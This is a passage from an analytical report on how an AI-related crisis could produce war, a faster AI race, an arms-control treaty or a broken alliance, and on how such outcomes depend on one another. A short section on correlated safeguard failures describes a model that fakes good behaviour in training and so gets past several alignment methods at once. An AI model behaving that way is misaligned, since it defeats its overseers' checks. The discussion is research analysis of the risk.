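The multiplier for new alliances is also hard to interpret. An ally that lost access to American AI might look for another partner and then leave. But Leeds and Savun point out that some states look for a new partner because they already want to leave, in which case the new alliance doesn't cause the break. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation for why peacetime coordination raises the risk. One possibility is that ambitious plans fail early, as a 1980 plan to merge the Syrian and Libyan armed forces did.

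The 2.7 per cent rate looks too high for modern American alliances. In the early 1950s the United States made defence treaties with the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Counted separately by partner, these alliances have lasted about 360 years in total. A rate of 2.7 per cent a year would have produced around ten breaks over that time, if Washington had replaced each alliance that ended. There were two, with Taiwan and New Zealand, which is about 0.6 per cent a year, or 1.1 per cent over two years.

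Democracy and unequal power may explain part of the difference, although several of these allies were dictatorships for long periods. There were also only two breaks, and a third would have raised the rate by half. The break with Taiwan came when Jimmy Carter's administration moved American recognition to the People's Republic of China, as The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?* recounts. So an ally can lose its treaty without a quarrel, because its protector wants better relations with a rival. This could conceivably happen if Washington and Beijing grew closer after an AI crisis.

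### Four quarrels between allies

| Quarrel | What happened | Did a member leave the treaty or suspend its obligations within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington, which blocked financial help for Britain until it agreed to withdraw | No |
| France and NATO, 1966 | Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command and told allied troops to leave France | No |
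| New Zealand and ANZUS, 1985 | New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer that might have carried nuclear weapons | Yes, the United States in August 1986 |
| American spying, 2013 | Germany learned that American intelligence had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone | No |

Suez is the closest of the four to a dispute about retaliation. The United States used its financial power against Britain, its closest ally, in the middle of a military operation, yet the two signed their nuclear agreement less than two years later. France concluded that it couldn't rely on Washington and kept developing its own bomb. Since Britain and France responded so differently to the same quarrel, it would be rash to assume that all of America's allies would react to an AI crisis in the same way.

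In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's joint command and forced NATO to move its headquarters from Paris to Belgium, but France never left the treaty, and it rejoined the command in 2009. The US spying on Germany revealed in 2013 resembles the case in which one ally's agency harms another ally. Germany asked the United States for an agreement not to spy on each other and didn't get one, and in 2014 it told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave the country. Neither government treated the defence treaty as something to bargain with.

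New Zealand, a party to the 1951 ANZUS defence treaty with Australia and the United States, is the exception. The United States had a policy of not saying which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships effectively excluded much of the US Navy. The Americans first cut back intelligence sharing and joint exercises, then suspended their security obligations to New Zealand about eighteen months after it refused a ship visit. The United States was the stronger ally, and it probably did this because it lost little by doing so and didn't want other allies to copy the ban. Cooperation recovered slowly, and no American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016.

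A similar dispute could arise over AI. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, an ally might ban ships and aircraft that carry such systems. The US armed forces might refuse to say which of theirs carry them, and Washington would again have to choose between keeping that information secret and keeping its ally. A crisis seems more likely to end a treaty this way than by making an ally angry enough to withdraw.

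These four cases are famous quarrels, so they don't give a base rate of one in four. Hundreds of smaller disputes between allies ended with an apology or nothing.

### What experts expect of NATO

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036*. Of these respondents, 44 per cent expected that NATO would no longer exist in its current form in 2036, and 39 per cent did not expect the United States to keep its central role. Thirty-five per cent expected NATO's influence to grow, and the same share expected it to shrink. About half of the respondents were American, and roughly three-quarters were men.

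These results are weak evidence about formal breakdown. NATO might no longer exist "in its current form" if it had a European commander and fewer American troops, even if every member still belonged to it. The survey also covered the next ten years rather than the next two.

More than 40 per cent of the same respondents expected another world war within a decade. The Atlantic Council had first asked about this a year earlier, in a survey of 357 people in late November and early December 2024. In that survey, published as *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), 40 per cent expected a world war by 2035, defined as a multifront conflict among great powers. Forty-five per cent agreed that Russia and NATO would fight each other directly within ten years, up from 29 per cent the year before.

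The 40 per cent is the share of respondents who expect a world war, not the probability of one. If every respondent had put the chance at 45 per cent, they could all have answered no, and the survey would have reported zero. The historian Philip Zelikow, whom the 2025 edition quotes, put the probability of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 per cent.

### About 4 per cent

Neither survey covered what an AI crisis would do to an alliance, so an estimate must start from base rates. As with war, a break should count only if the crisis involves states on both sides of the break. A serious crisis might involve the United States and three of its alliances, such as NATO and those with Japan and Australia. Over two years, that makes six alliance-years. At the annual rate of 0.6 per cent from America's Pacific alliances, the chance that at least one breaks is a little over 3 per cent.

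A crisis would further strain alliances that are already in poor condition, so the estimate might rise by half. But formal withdrawal is slow. A NATO member must give a year's notice, and a 2023 US law bars the president from leaving the alliance without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. These obstacles might lower the estimate by only a fifth, because a president could try to get around the law and a suspension could be quicker. Together, the two adjustments give an estimate of about 4 per cent.

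The chance of at least one alliance breaking would be about 1 per cent if the crisis involved only one alliance and added no strain, and about 10 per cent if it tripled the usual risk to all three. A range of 1 to 10 per cent therefore seems reasonable.

Who gets blamed probably affects the chance of an alliance breaking less than the chance of war or a treaty. If leaders blamed a hostile state, the chance might be 3 per cent, because a common enemy would give allies a reason to stay together. It might also be 3 per cent if they blamed a rogue agent, criminals or a friendly country's company, since allies would be angry but would still want protection. It might be 6 per cent if nobody knew who was responsible or governments disagreed, because one ally could demand support for a retaliation that another considered a mistake. Weighted by the same shares of crises as before, these figures also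 average about 4 per cent.

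## What makes these outcomes more or less likely to occur together?

The best guesses so far are 3 per cent for war, 6 for a treaty, 30 for a faster race and 4 for the end of an alliance. But if an alliance has just collapsed, a foreign minister needs a new estimate of the chance of war. Six things can connect these outcomes: the severity of the crisis, leaders' beliefs about AI, one outcome causing another, one outcome blocking another, systems that several governments share, and the forecaster's ignorance.

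### How bad the crisis is

A more severe crisis makes every large response more likely, so seeing one is evidence that the others are coming. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down hospitals and water pumps in several American cities and kills 5,000 people. Voters demand retaliation, and Congress votes more money for military AI. American and Chinese diplomats get permission to discuss limits that both governments had refused, while allies argue over whose networks let the attackers in. If the attack had killed nobody, perhaps none of this would have happened.

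Suppose one crisis in ten is very severe, with a 12 per cent chance of war and a 24 per cent chance of a treaty. In the rest, the chance of war is 2 per cent and the chance of a treaty is 4 per cent. These invented numbers average out to the earlier estimates of 3 and 6 per cent. If we learn only that there was a treaty, the chance that the crisis was very severe rises from 10 to 40 per cent, and the chance of war doubles to 6 per cent, although the treaty did nothing to cause a war.

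Severity makes war and a treaty more likely to occur together, but blame makes them less likely to. In the earlier estimates, blaming a hostile state makes war more likely, while blaming a rogue agent or criminals makes a treaty more likely.

### A belief that AI will decide who dominates

A crisis could also convince leaders that the country with the best AI will dominate the rest. Suppose spies steal a leading American model, and advisers tell the president that China could soon use it to find American nuclear submarines. The president doubles spending on military AI. Chinese leaders have heard the same arguments and start planning a strike on American data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) predicts that leaders who fear a rival's permanent lead will speed up deployment, weaken safety rules, spy on rival laboratories and perhaps disrupt their infrastructure.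 If leaders instead expect slow progress that others can copy, the result may look more like ordinary competition over technology.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this into a strict argument. They say that the case for racing to superintelligence needs two assumptions:

1. The first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
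2. States are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would do.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions held, an American project would threaten China's survival, though they don't defend either one. China would then have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

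They consider and reject three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. If China didn't understand what superintelligence means, there would be no rival to race against. If the United States tried to hide the project, its energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security doesn't help much either. If China can steal the results, the United States gains no lead, and if it can't, force may be China's only remaining option.

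The argument shows that China would have a motive for war, but not that war is likely. A state that cares most about survival also has good reason to fear nuclear retaliation, so it would have to believe that its strike would work and that the war would stay limited. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. They also expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

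Katzke and Futerman also dismiss their first way out too quickly. Washington could race because it wrongly believes that China is racing, or because it fears that China will start later. In either case, China would have little motive to attack. This is plausible because Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many Americans believe that a race is under way. The arms-race branch also counts growth in computing power and military spending, which could come from drones and chatbots that threaten nobody's survival.

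A narrower version of the argument seems right. If leaders in both countries come to believe that AI will bring decisive power, a faster race and a war both become more likely. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether any single step in AI would bring dominance, because a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. A leader who accepted this would have less reason to race or to attack.

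The same belief can also favour a treaty. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, compared with 64 per cent in the earlier example based on RAND's game. The threshold is lower because Katzke and Futerman consider racing alone nearly worthless, since it could bring war, loss of control or tyranny at home. They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would need enormous data centres.

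Trust therefore largely determines whether the belief leads to a race or a treaty. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if America builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

### When one outcome causes another

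A broken alliance could make an attack more likely. Suppose the United States suspends its obligations to an Asian ally after a quarrel about an AI agent. One of the ally's neighbours decides that the Americans won't fight and seizes a disputed island, and more than 1,000 people die in the battle for it.

A faster race could also lead to war. If American purchases of AI chips doubled in a year, Beijing might decide to strike while it still could. The race would make miscalculation more likely too. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win, as Rendall and colleagues point out. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers were already inside its networks.

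Within two years, however, a war is more likely to speed up the AI race than the race is to cause a war. The race would have to become visibly faster before it frightened anyone into attacking, whereas a parliament can raise military spending within weeks of a war starting. After the Korean War began in June 1950, American military spending more than tripled in three years. The effect could outlast the fighting. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the survivors of a nuclear war to be more fearful and hostile, with a stronger incentive to rush towards powerful AI.

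The Korean War also strengthened America's alliances. During the war, NATO set up its joint command and the United States signed the first of its Pacific defence treaties. An attack by a common enemy can therefore make an alliance less likely to break, even though a broken alliance makes an attack more likely.

### When one outcome blocks another

War can end treaty talks. Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have nearly agreed on a limit for the largest data centres when their navies start fighting near Taiwan. The delegations go home, and senators who might have supported the treaty can no longer vote for it. Similarly, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a treaty limiting nuclear missiles, which he had signed that June, and the Senate never approved it.

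A treaty can in turn slow the race and remove a motive for preventive attack. Cotton-Barratt suggests agreements that share the power AI brings as well as its material benefits, so that no nuclear state sees war as its best option. But he warns that if some states kept working in secret during a temporary pause, progress afterward could be more sudden and more dangerous than without one.

The danger of war might also slow the race, which would make war and a faster race less likely to occur together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped for such a slowdown when they proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The effect is probably weak, because it depends on threats that Mazarr and others have good reason to doubt.

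### Systems that fail together

Suppose officials in Washington, London and Tokyo each ask an AI model to analyse the traces of a cyberattack. All three models wrongly attribute a criminal gang's code to Chinese intelligence. Each government treats the others' agreement as confirmation, and they prepare to retaliate together. A single attack could also cut off both the US–China incident channel and the allies' own consultations if they used the same satellite network.

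AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

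Taking a vote among several models may therefore achieve little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but wrong answers too often won the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The "right" answer was whichever one most of 100 people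 had chosen, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used readings of models' internal activity to test how often two models accept the same false claim. The correlation between errors, which is 1 when two models always fail together and 0 when their errors are unrelated, was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

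We can't work out how often all systems will fail together from how often pairs of them do. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard calculation based on pairs of models predicted. How often they all fail also depends on the form of the task. On a set of difficult science questions, at least one model got each question right when the test was multiple choice, but all of them failed on 12.7 per cent when they had to write their own answers.

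These experiments mostly used exam questions. Working out who is behind a cyberattack is a different task, and human analysts can check the result. But the experiments are still good reason not to count agreement between three governments' AI systems as three independent pieces of evidence. A shared mistake would make war more likely, but it could also keep an alliance together for a while, because the allies would all be wrong in the same way.

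Safeguards can fail together too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail at the same time, the chance that all ten fail is 10 per cent, the same as with a single safeguard.

Dung and Mai then check seven real or proposed ways of making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one are three of the cheaper methods, and they share five weaknesses. For example, a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour might get past all three methods. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaved well in training but differently in new situations. Having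 AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge and adjusting a model's internal representations directly are a more promising pair, because they share only one clear weakness.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning rather than tests. We also can't tell from a shared weakness how likely a joint failure is. Still, if one flaw got past every safeguard on a popular model, the power companies, ministries and armies that used it could all be harmed on the same day. That would make the crisis more severe and raise the chance of all four branches.

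### When the estimates are wrong together

Some of the dependence comes from the forecaster's own assumptions. Suppose a forecaster assumes that governments will treat AI incidents as technical problems, and so gives all four branches low probabilities. Then a crisis happens, and within weeks an ally suspends its defence treaty. The forecaster should now raise the other three estimates, even if the suspension has no effect on those outcomes, because the same mistaken assumption had kept all four low.

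A shared mistake can raise some estimates and lower others. If leaders blamed a hostile state twice as often as in the earlier estimates, and blamed a rogue agent, criminals or a friendly country's company correspondingly less often, the chance of war would rise to 4.4 per cent and the chance of a faster race to about 37 per cent. The chance of a treaty would fall to about 5 per cent, and the chance of a broken alliance would hardly change.

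Risks supported by separate arguments can still depend on one another. *Against racing to AGI* lists five catastrophic risks, including preventive war and a takeover by AI, and calls them independent because rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. But the paper concedes in a note that all five require AI to become much more capable, so if that doesn't happen, none of them will occur. This kind of dependence is also why some forecasters attributed so much of the total risk of catastrophe to AI. The same note adds that some of the risks may move in opposite directions. If AI turned out to be unlikely to take over, people might be more likely to misuse it.

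### The six pairs

The table gives the likely sign of the dependence between each pair of branches. A positive sign means that one outcome makes the other more likely, or is at least evidence for it. The signs are judgements, and the last column shows where another source of dependence has the opposite effect.

| Pair | Likely sign | Main reason | Opposite pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and treaty | Slightly negative | Fighting halts talks, and blaming a hostile state favours war over a treaty | **Strong:** a severe crisis or fear of AI's power can favour both |
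| War and faster race | Positive | War raises military spending, and blaming a hostile state favours both | **Weak:** fear of attack might restrain the race |
| War and alliance breakdown | Slightly positive | A broken alliance invites attack, and allies may refuse to fight | **Strong:** a common enemy unites allies |
| Treaty and faster race | Negative | A treaty limits AI, and distrust speeds up the race while blocking a treaty | **Moderate:** countries may build quickly before the limits begin |
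| Treaty and alliance breakdown | Near zero | Washington might abandon an ally to improve relations with Beijing | **Moderate:** blaming a rogue agent favours a treaty and divides allies less than uncertainty does |
| Faster race and alliance breakdown | Slightly positive | A country that is racing may keep its best AI from its allies | **Moderate:** a hostile rival speeds up the race but unites allies |

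War and a faster race have the clearest link. Even a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would probably still make a faster race more likely. It could sharply reduce the supply of computing power, but military spending would rise, and an increase in either is enough to count as a faster race.

The link between war and a treaty is the hardest to judge. Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided war in the Cuban missile crisis and reached agreements in 1963, so under the definitions used here the case counts as a treaty without a war. It suggests that a frightening clash that stopped short of war could make a treaty more likely. A war would probably make one less likely, because two countries that had lost a thousand soldiers fighting each other would have to stop, negotiate and ratify an agreement before the two years ran out.

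## How is the chance of several outcomes together calculated?

A government that could cope with either a war or a broken alliance might not cope with both, so it needs to know how likely they are to happen together. Their separate probabilities only narrow this chance to a range. To calculate it, we also need to know how the outcomes are connected.

### Limits that always hold

Call the two probabilities *p* and *q*. Two outcomes can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs at all, so their joint probability is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. Very likely outcomes also have to overlap. If 90 per cent of crises lead to an inquiry and 60 per cent lead to sanctions, at least 50 per cent must lead to both, because only 10 per cent of crises have no inquiry. In symbols:

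```
max(0, p + q − 1)  ≤  P(both)          ≤  min(p, q)
max(p, q)          ≤  P(at least one)  ≤  min(1, p + q)
```

These limits hold however the outcomes are connected. With a 3 per cent chance of war and a 4 per cent chance of a broken alliance, the chance of both lies between 0 and 3 per cent. If the two were independent, it would be 0.03 × 0.04, or 0.12 per cent, near the bottom of that range. Assuming that rare outcomes are independent is therefore close to assuming that they never happen together.

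The gap grows with the number of outcomes. With the best guesses of 3, 6, 30 and 4 per cent, all four branches would happen together in about one crisis in 46,000 if they were independent, but dependence could raise that to as many as 3 in 100. The chance of at least one branch happening is much less sensitive to dependence. It must lie between 30 and 43 per cent, and is 39 per cent if the branches are independent.

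The limits also apply when the probabilities are ranges. War had a range of 1 to 7 per cent and a broken alliance 1 to 10 per cent, so the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 7 per cent. That is too wide to plan with, but the limits are still useful for finding mistakes. A forecaster who gave war a 3 per cent chance, and war together with a broken alliance a 5 per cent chance, would be wrong because the two together cannot be more likely than war alone.

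### The chain rule

To get an exact joint probability, we multiply the chance of one outcome by the chance of the next given that one, then by the chance of the next given both, and so on:

```
P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)
```

This *chain rule*, already applied to the four-step path to war, holds whether or not the events are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses it for an AI catastrophe that might end in human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The rule multiplies the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that it then ends in at least one of these outcomes. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each outcome is valid only if those are independent once the catastrophe has happened. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one,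 multiplying would give a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three. The true figure could be as low as 70 per cent if no two of the outcomes ever occurred together, or as high as 90 per cent if all three always did.

The calculation can start from either outcome and give the same result, so it can be used to check a forecaster's answers. Suppose someone gives war a 3 per cent chance, a broken alliance 4 per cent, and a broken alliance given war 60 per cent. The chance of both is then 0.03 × 0.60, or 1.8 per cent. Dividing this by the 4 per cent chance of a broken alliance shows that the forecaster must also expect 45 per cent of broken alliances to come with a war. If that seems too high to them, they should change at least one of the three numbers.

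### A worked example

The next example shows how a common cause changes the joint probability. Its numbers are invented and differ from the best guesses above. One crisis in ten is severe and the rest are contained. The chance of war is 8 per cent in a severe crisis and 0.2 per cent in a contained one. The chance that an alliance breaks is 20 per cent in a severe crisis and 1 per cent in a contained one. Once we know how severe the crisis is, the two outcomes are independent.

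```
Crisis
├── severe (0.10)
│   ├── war (0.08)
│   │   ├── alliance breaks (0.20) ... 0.001600
│   │   └── alliance holds  (0.80) ... 0.006400
│   └── no war (0.92)
│       ├── alliance breaks (0.20) ... 0.018400
│       └── alliance holds  (0.80) ... 0.073600
└── contained (0.90)
    ├── war (0.002)
    │   ├── alliance breaks (0.01) ... 0.000018
    │   └── alliance holds  (0.99) ... 0.001782
    └── no war (0.998)
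        ├── alliance breaks (0.01) ... 0.008982
        └── alliance holds  (0.99) ... 0.889218
```

The number at the end of each path comes from the chain rule. Adding up the paths that include a war gives a marginal probability of 0.98 per cent, and the same sum for a broken alliance gives 2.9 per cent. Two paths include both, and they add up to 0.001618, or about 0.16 per cent. The results are easier to picture as counts in 100,000 crises:

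| | Alliance breaks | Alliance holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 162 | 818 | 980 |
| No war | 2,738 | 96,282 | 99,020 |
| Total | 2,900 | 97,100 | 100,000 |

Multiplying the overall chances of the two outcomes, which assumes they are independent, gives 0.0098 × 0.029, or about 28 crises in 100,000 with both outcomes. The true number is 162 in 100,000, which is 5.7 times as high, and 160 of those 162 crises are severe.

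An alliance breaks in 16.5 per cent of the crises that lead to war (162 of 980), compared with 2.9 per cent of all crises. This is because 82 per cent of the wars happen in severe crises, so a war is strong evidence that the crisis is severe. In the example, war itself does not cause alliances to break.

This dependence disappears once the severity of the crisis is known. In a severe crisis, the chance of war is 8 per cent whether or not an alliance has just broken. The dependence therefore matters most to people planning before a crisis and to leaders in its first days, who may not know how bad it will get. In a real crisis, some dependence would probably remain even then, because one outcome can cause another.

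The chance of at least one of the two outcomes falls only slightly, from 3.85 per cent under independence to 3.72 per cent with severity as a common cause. It falls because wars and broken alliances occur together more often, which leaves more crises with neither. A forecaster who wanted to know only whether at least one would occur could assume independence with little loss of accuracy.

### A small correlation can hide a strong link

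Statisticians often summarise dependence with a *correlation coefficient*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent events. For two events that either happen or don't, the formula is

```
(P(both) − p × q) / √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))
```

In the example, war makes a broken alliance more than five times as likely, even though the correlation between the two is only 0.08, which many analysts would dismiss as too small to matter.

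The coefficient stays small when events are rare. Even if every war came with a broken alliance, it would reach only 0.58, because most broken alliances would come without a war. If the two never happened together, it would be −0.017, which is hard to tell from the zero that independence would give. The conditional probability, or the ratio of the joint probability to the one independence implies, shows the connection much more clearly.

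Historical evidence probably couldn't show the link either. Suppose a historian found 100 independent crises that fitted the example exactly. There would be an 85 per cent chance that none of them had led to both a war and a broken alliance. If the two outcomes were independent, that chance would be 97 per cent. Finding no such case would be the most likely result either way, so it would do little to show whether the outcomes were linked. Estimates of dependence between rare outcomes therefore have to come mostly from judgements about causes.

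### When a war blocks a treaty

The example can also include a treaty, with a 30 per cent chance in a severe crisis and a 3 per cent chance in a contained one. Its marginal probability is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 5.7 per cent. If only severity connects the treaty with war, the chance of both is 0.00245. This is 4.4 times the 0.00056 expected under independence, so war and a treaty appear closely linked.

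All three outcomes would happen in about 48 crises in 100,000, compared with fewer than two if they were independent. Multiplying the marginal probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of all three by a factor of about 30, up from 5.7 for two outcomes, and the error grows as a scenario adds more disasters.

Suppose next that fighting disrupts negotiations, and that a war in a severe crisis cuts the chance of a treaty from 30 to 5 per cent. We can keep the overall chance of a treaty in severe crises at 30 per cent by raising it slightly, to 32.2 per cent, in the severe crises without a war. The chance of both outcomes is then

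```
0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05  +  0.9 × 0.002 × 0.03  =  0.00045
```

This is below the 0.00056 for independent outcomes, so the sign of the dependence has reversed. The marginal probabilities of war and of a treaty have not changed, so nobody could tell from them alone whether a war makes a treaty more or less likely.

The blocking effect has to be very strong to make the overall correlation negative. In the example, war and a treaty become independent overall when a war in a severe crisis cuts the chance of a treaty from 30 per cent to 6.3 per cent. If a war only halved the chance, to 15 per cent, the two would still happen together more than twice as often as if they were independent. A historian who pooled all the crises might then conclude that wars help to produce treaties, although in every severe crisis a war made a treaty less likely.

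### Blame as the common cause

We can do the same calculation with the earlier estimates for the four branches, which depended on whom leaders blame. In the table, we keep the same three groups of crises and assume the outcomes are independent once we know whom leaders blame.

| Pair | If independent | With blame as a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| War and treaty | 0.18% | 0.11% |
| War and faster race | 0.92% | 1.22% |
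| War and broken alliance | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Treaty and faster race | 1.86% | 1.52% |
| Treaty and broken alliance | 0.24% | 0.22% |
| Faster race and broken alliance | 1.19% | 1.23% |

Blame has much less effect here than severity did in the invented example. War and a faster race happen together about a third more often than they would if they were independent, and war and a treaty happen together about 40 per cent less often. Most of the other changes are too small to matter, given how rough the estimates are. Blaming a hostile state makes war more likely but doesn't endanger alliances, so the figures for war and damage to alliances together hardly change.

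These six figures leave out severity, which would raise them all. For war and a treaty, we can add it using the earlier illustrative numbers, which make the two happen together twice as often as they would if they were independent. If severity changes both chances by the same proportion whoever is blamed, we can multiply the factors of 2 and 0.62 to get about 1.2, so war and a treaty would happen together slightly more often than if they were independent. But a war would need to cut the chance of a treaty by only about a fifth to cancel this, and fighting would probably cut it by more. A slightly negative link therefore still seems right, though different numbers for severity could easily change that.

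### When nobody knows the rate

We can also calculate the dependence that comes from a forecaster's own ignorance. Suppose two outcomes have the same unknown chance of following a crisis. One theory puts it at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, and we think the theories are equally likely to be right. The average is 5.05 per cent, so it is tempting to put the chance of both outcomes at 5.05 per cent squared, or 0.26 per cent. The correct calculation works out the joint probability under each theory before averaging:

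```
0.5 × 0.001²  +  0.5 × 0.1²  =  0.0050
```

The chance of both outcomes is 0.50 per cent, almost twice the result of multiplying their separate chances. If one of the outcomes happens, the theory with the higher rate becomes about 99 per cent likely to be right, which raises the chance of the other outcome from 5.05 to 9.9 per cent.

For any two events with the same unknown rate, the joint probability is the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rate, which measures how uncertain we are about it. More uncertainty therefore makes joint disasters more likely, even when the average stays the same. The joint probability can also be much more than twice what it would be if the events were independent. If the theory with the 10 per cent rate had only a 5 per cent chance of being right, the average would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Both outcomes would then happen in only 0.05 per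 cent of crises, but that is 14 times the square of the average.

In the earlier example from Ord and colleagues, a 1 per cent chance that an argument was flawed raised the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. Now suppose that the same argument rules out two different disasters. If it is flawed, each disaster has a 1 per cent chance, so the probability of both is about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Correcting each disaster's probability separately and then multiplying the results gives one in a hundred million, which is too small by a factor of about a hundred.

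Surveys suggest that forecasters carry assumptions from one risk to another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who expect a biological catastrophe are more likely to expect one from AI or nuclear weapons. Their answers are correlated even for risks that seem unrelated. The paper treats this as a sign of bias, and as one reason to prefer superforecasters to experts in a particular danger. People who are generally too pessimistic about catastrophe may be drawn to study it, whereas forecasters who are generally too optimistic should discover this when their forecasts fail. The paper acknowledges that experts may also know of dangers that superforecasters have missed.

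A correlation between people's answers isn't the same as a correlation between events. If we knew that the pessimists were simply gloomy, we could discount their forecasts. But when we don't know which group is right, their disagreement is part of our uncertainty, and we should handle it like the two theories above. A survey should ask each person for the chance that both outcomes happen, then average the answers. Averaging the forecasts for each outcome first and then multiplying the averages loses the dependence between the outcomes.

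### Expected losses add up

Dependence makes no difference to some decisions. Suppose that in the invented example a war causes a loss of 1,000 units and a broken alliance a loss of 100. The expected loss, meaning the average over many crises, is 0.0098 × 1,000 for war plus 0.029 × 100 for the alliance, or 12.7. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, this total is the same however often the two outcomes coincide. Overlap only concentrates the losses in fewer crises. An insurer that covered thousands of unrelated crises and had ample reserves could therefore set its basic price without knowing how often the outcomes overlap.

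The sum is too low if one outcome makes another worse. Losing an ally could make a war longer and bloodier, so suppose that the two together add an extra loss of 5,000. If they are independent, this adds 0.00028 × 5,000, or 1.4, to the expected loss, for a total of 14.1. If severity is a common cause of both, it adds 8.1, for a total of 20.8. Dependence raises the expected loss by almost half because the extra loss occurs only when both outcomes happen, which the common cause makes more likely.

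The Society of Actuaries' *Risk Aggregation and Risk Magnification* (2017) considers an insurer whose customers live longer than expected while interest rates fall, so that it pays out more and earns less. The loss from both at once is greater than the sum of the two separate losses, and a standard method based on correlations underestimates it even when it assumes perfect correlation. For example, an insurer that earns 5 per cent needs about 1,246 today to pay someone 100 a year for 20 years. It needs 163 more if the customer lives five years longer, and 242 more if it earns only 3 per cent. These add up to 405, but if both happen the insurer needs an extra 495, because it also earns less on the money for the five additional years.

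Losses can also overlap. If a war and a broken alliance would both close the same shipping route, adding the losses from each would count the closure twice.

### The chance of a combined disaster does not

Other decisions depend on how bad a single crisis could get. Suppose a foreign ministry has one crisis team, which could manage a war or a collapsing alliance but not both. It would pay for a second team if the chance of both happening exceeded 1 in 1,000. If the two outcomes are independent, the invented numbers give a chance of about 1 in 3,500, so the ministry should not hire the second team. If severity is a common cause of both, the chance is about 1 in 620, so it should. The expected number of wars and broken alliances is the same in both cases.

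The same issue arises with emergency funds, hospital beds, ammunition and the attention of a head of government. A country could have enough of each for any single disaster but run out of all of them if several happened in the same week. Reserves that are useful in several kinds of crisis are therefore particularly valuable. *A critique of The Precipice* goes further. It argues that probabilities for unprecedented events are unreliable and so recommends investing in resilience (the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it), though it accepts that work on specific risks can complement this. For the four branches, a government doesn't need to know whether the chance of a combined disaster is 0.1 or 0.2 per cent before it sets up a backup communications network, though it might need to know before it pays for something as expensive as a second army.

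Conditional probabilities can also make a good policy look bad. If a policy prevents the milder crises, those that remain will be worse on average. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about catastrophes from which humanity could recover. Suppose that better computer security would prevent half of the contained crises in the invented example and none of the severe ones. Out of every 100 crises, 55 would remain. The chance that a crisis leads to war would rise from 0.98 to 1.6 per cent, even though the expected number of wars would fall by about 9 per cent.

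### What removing one risk is worth

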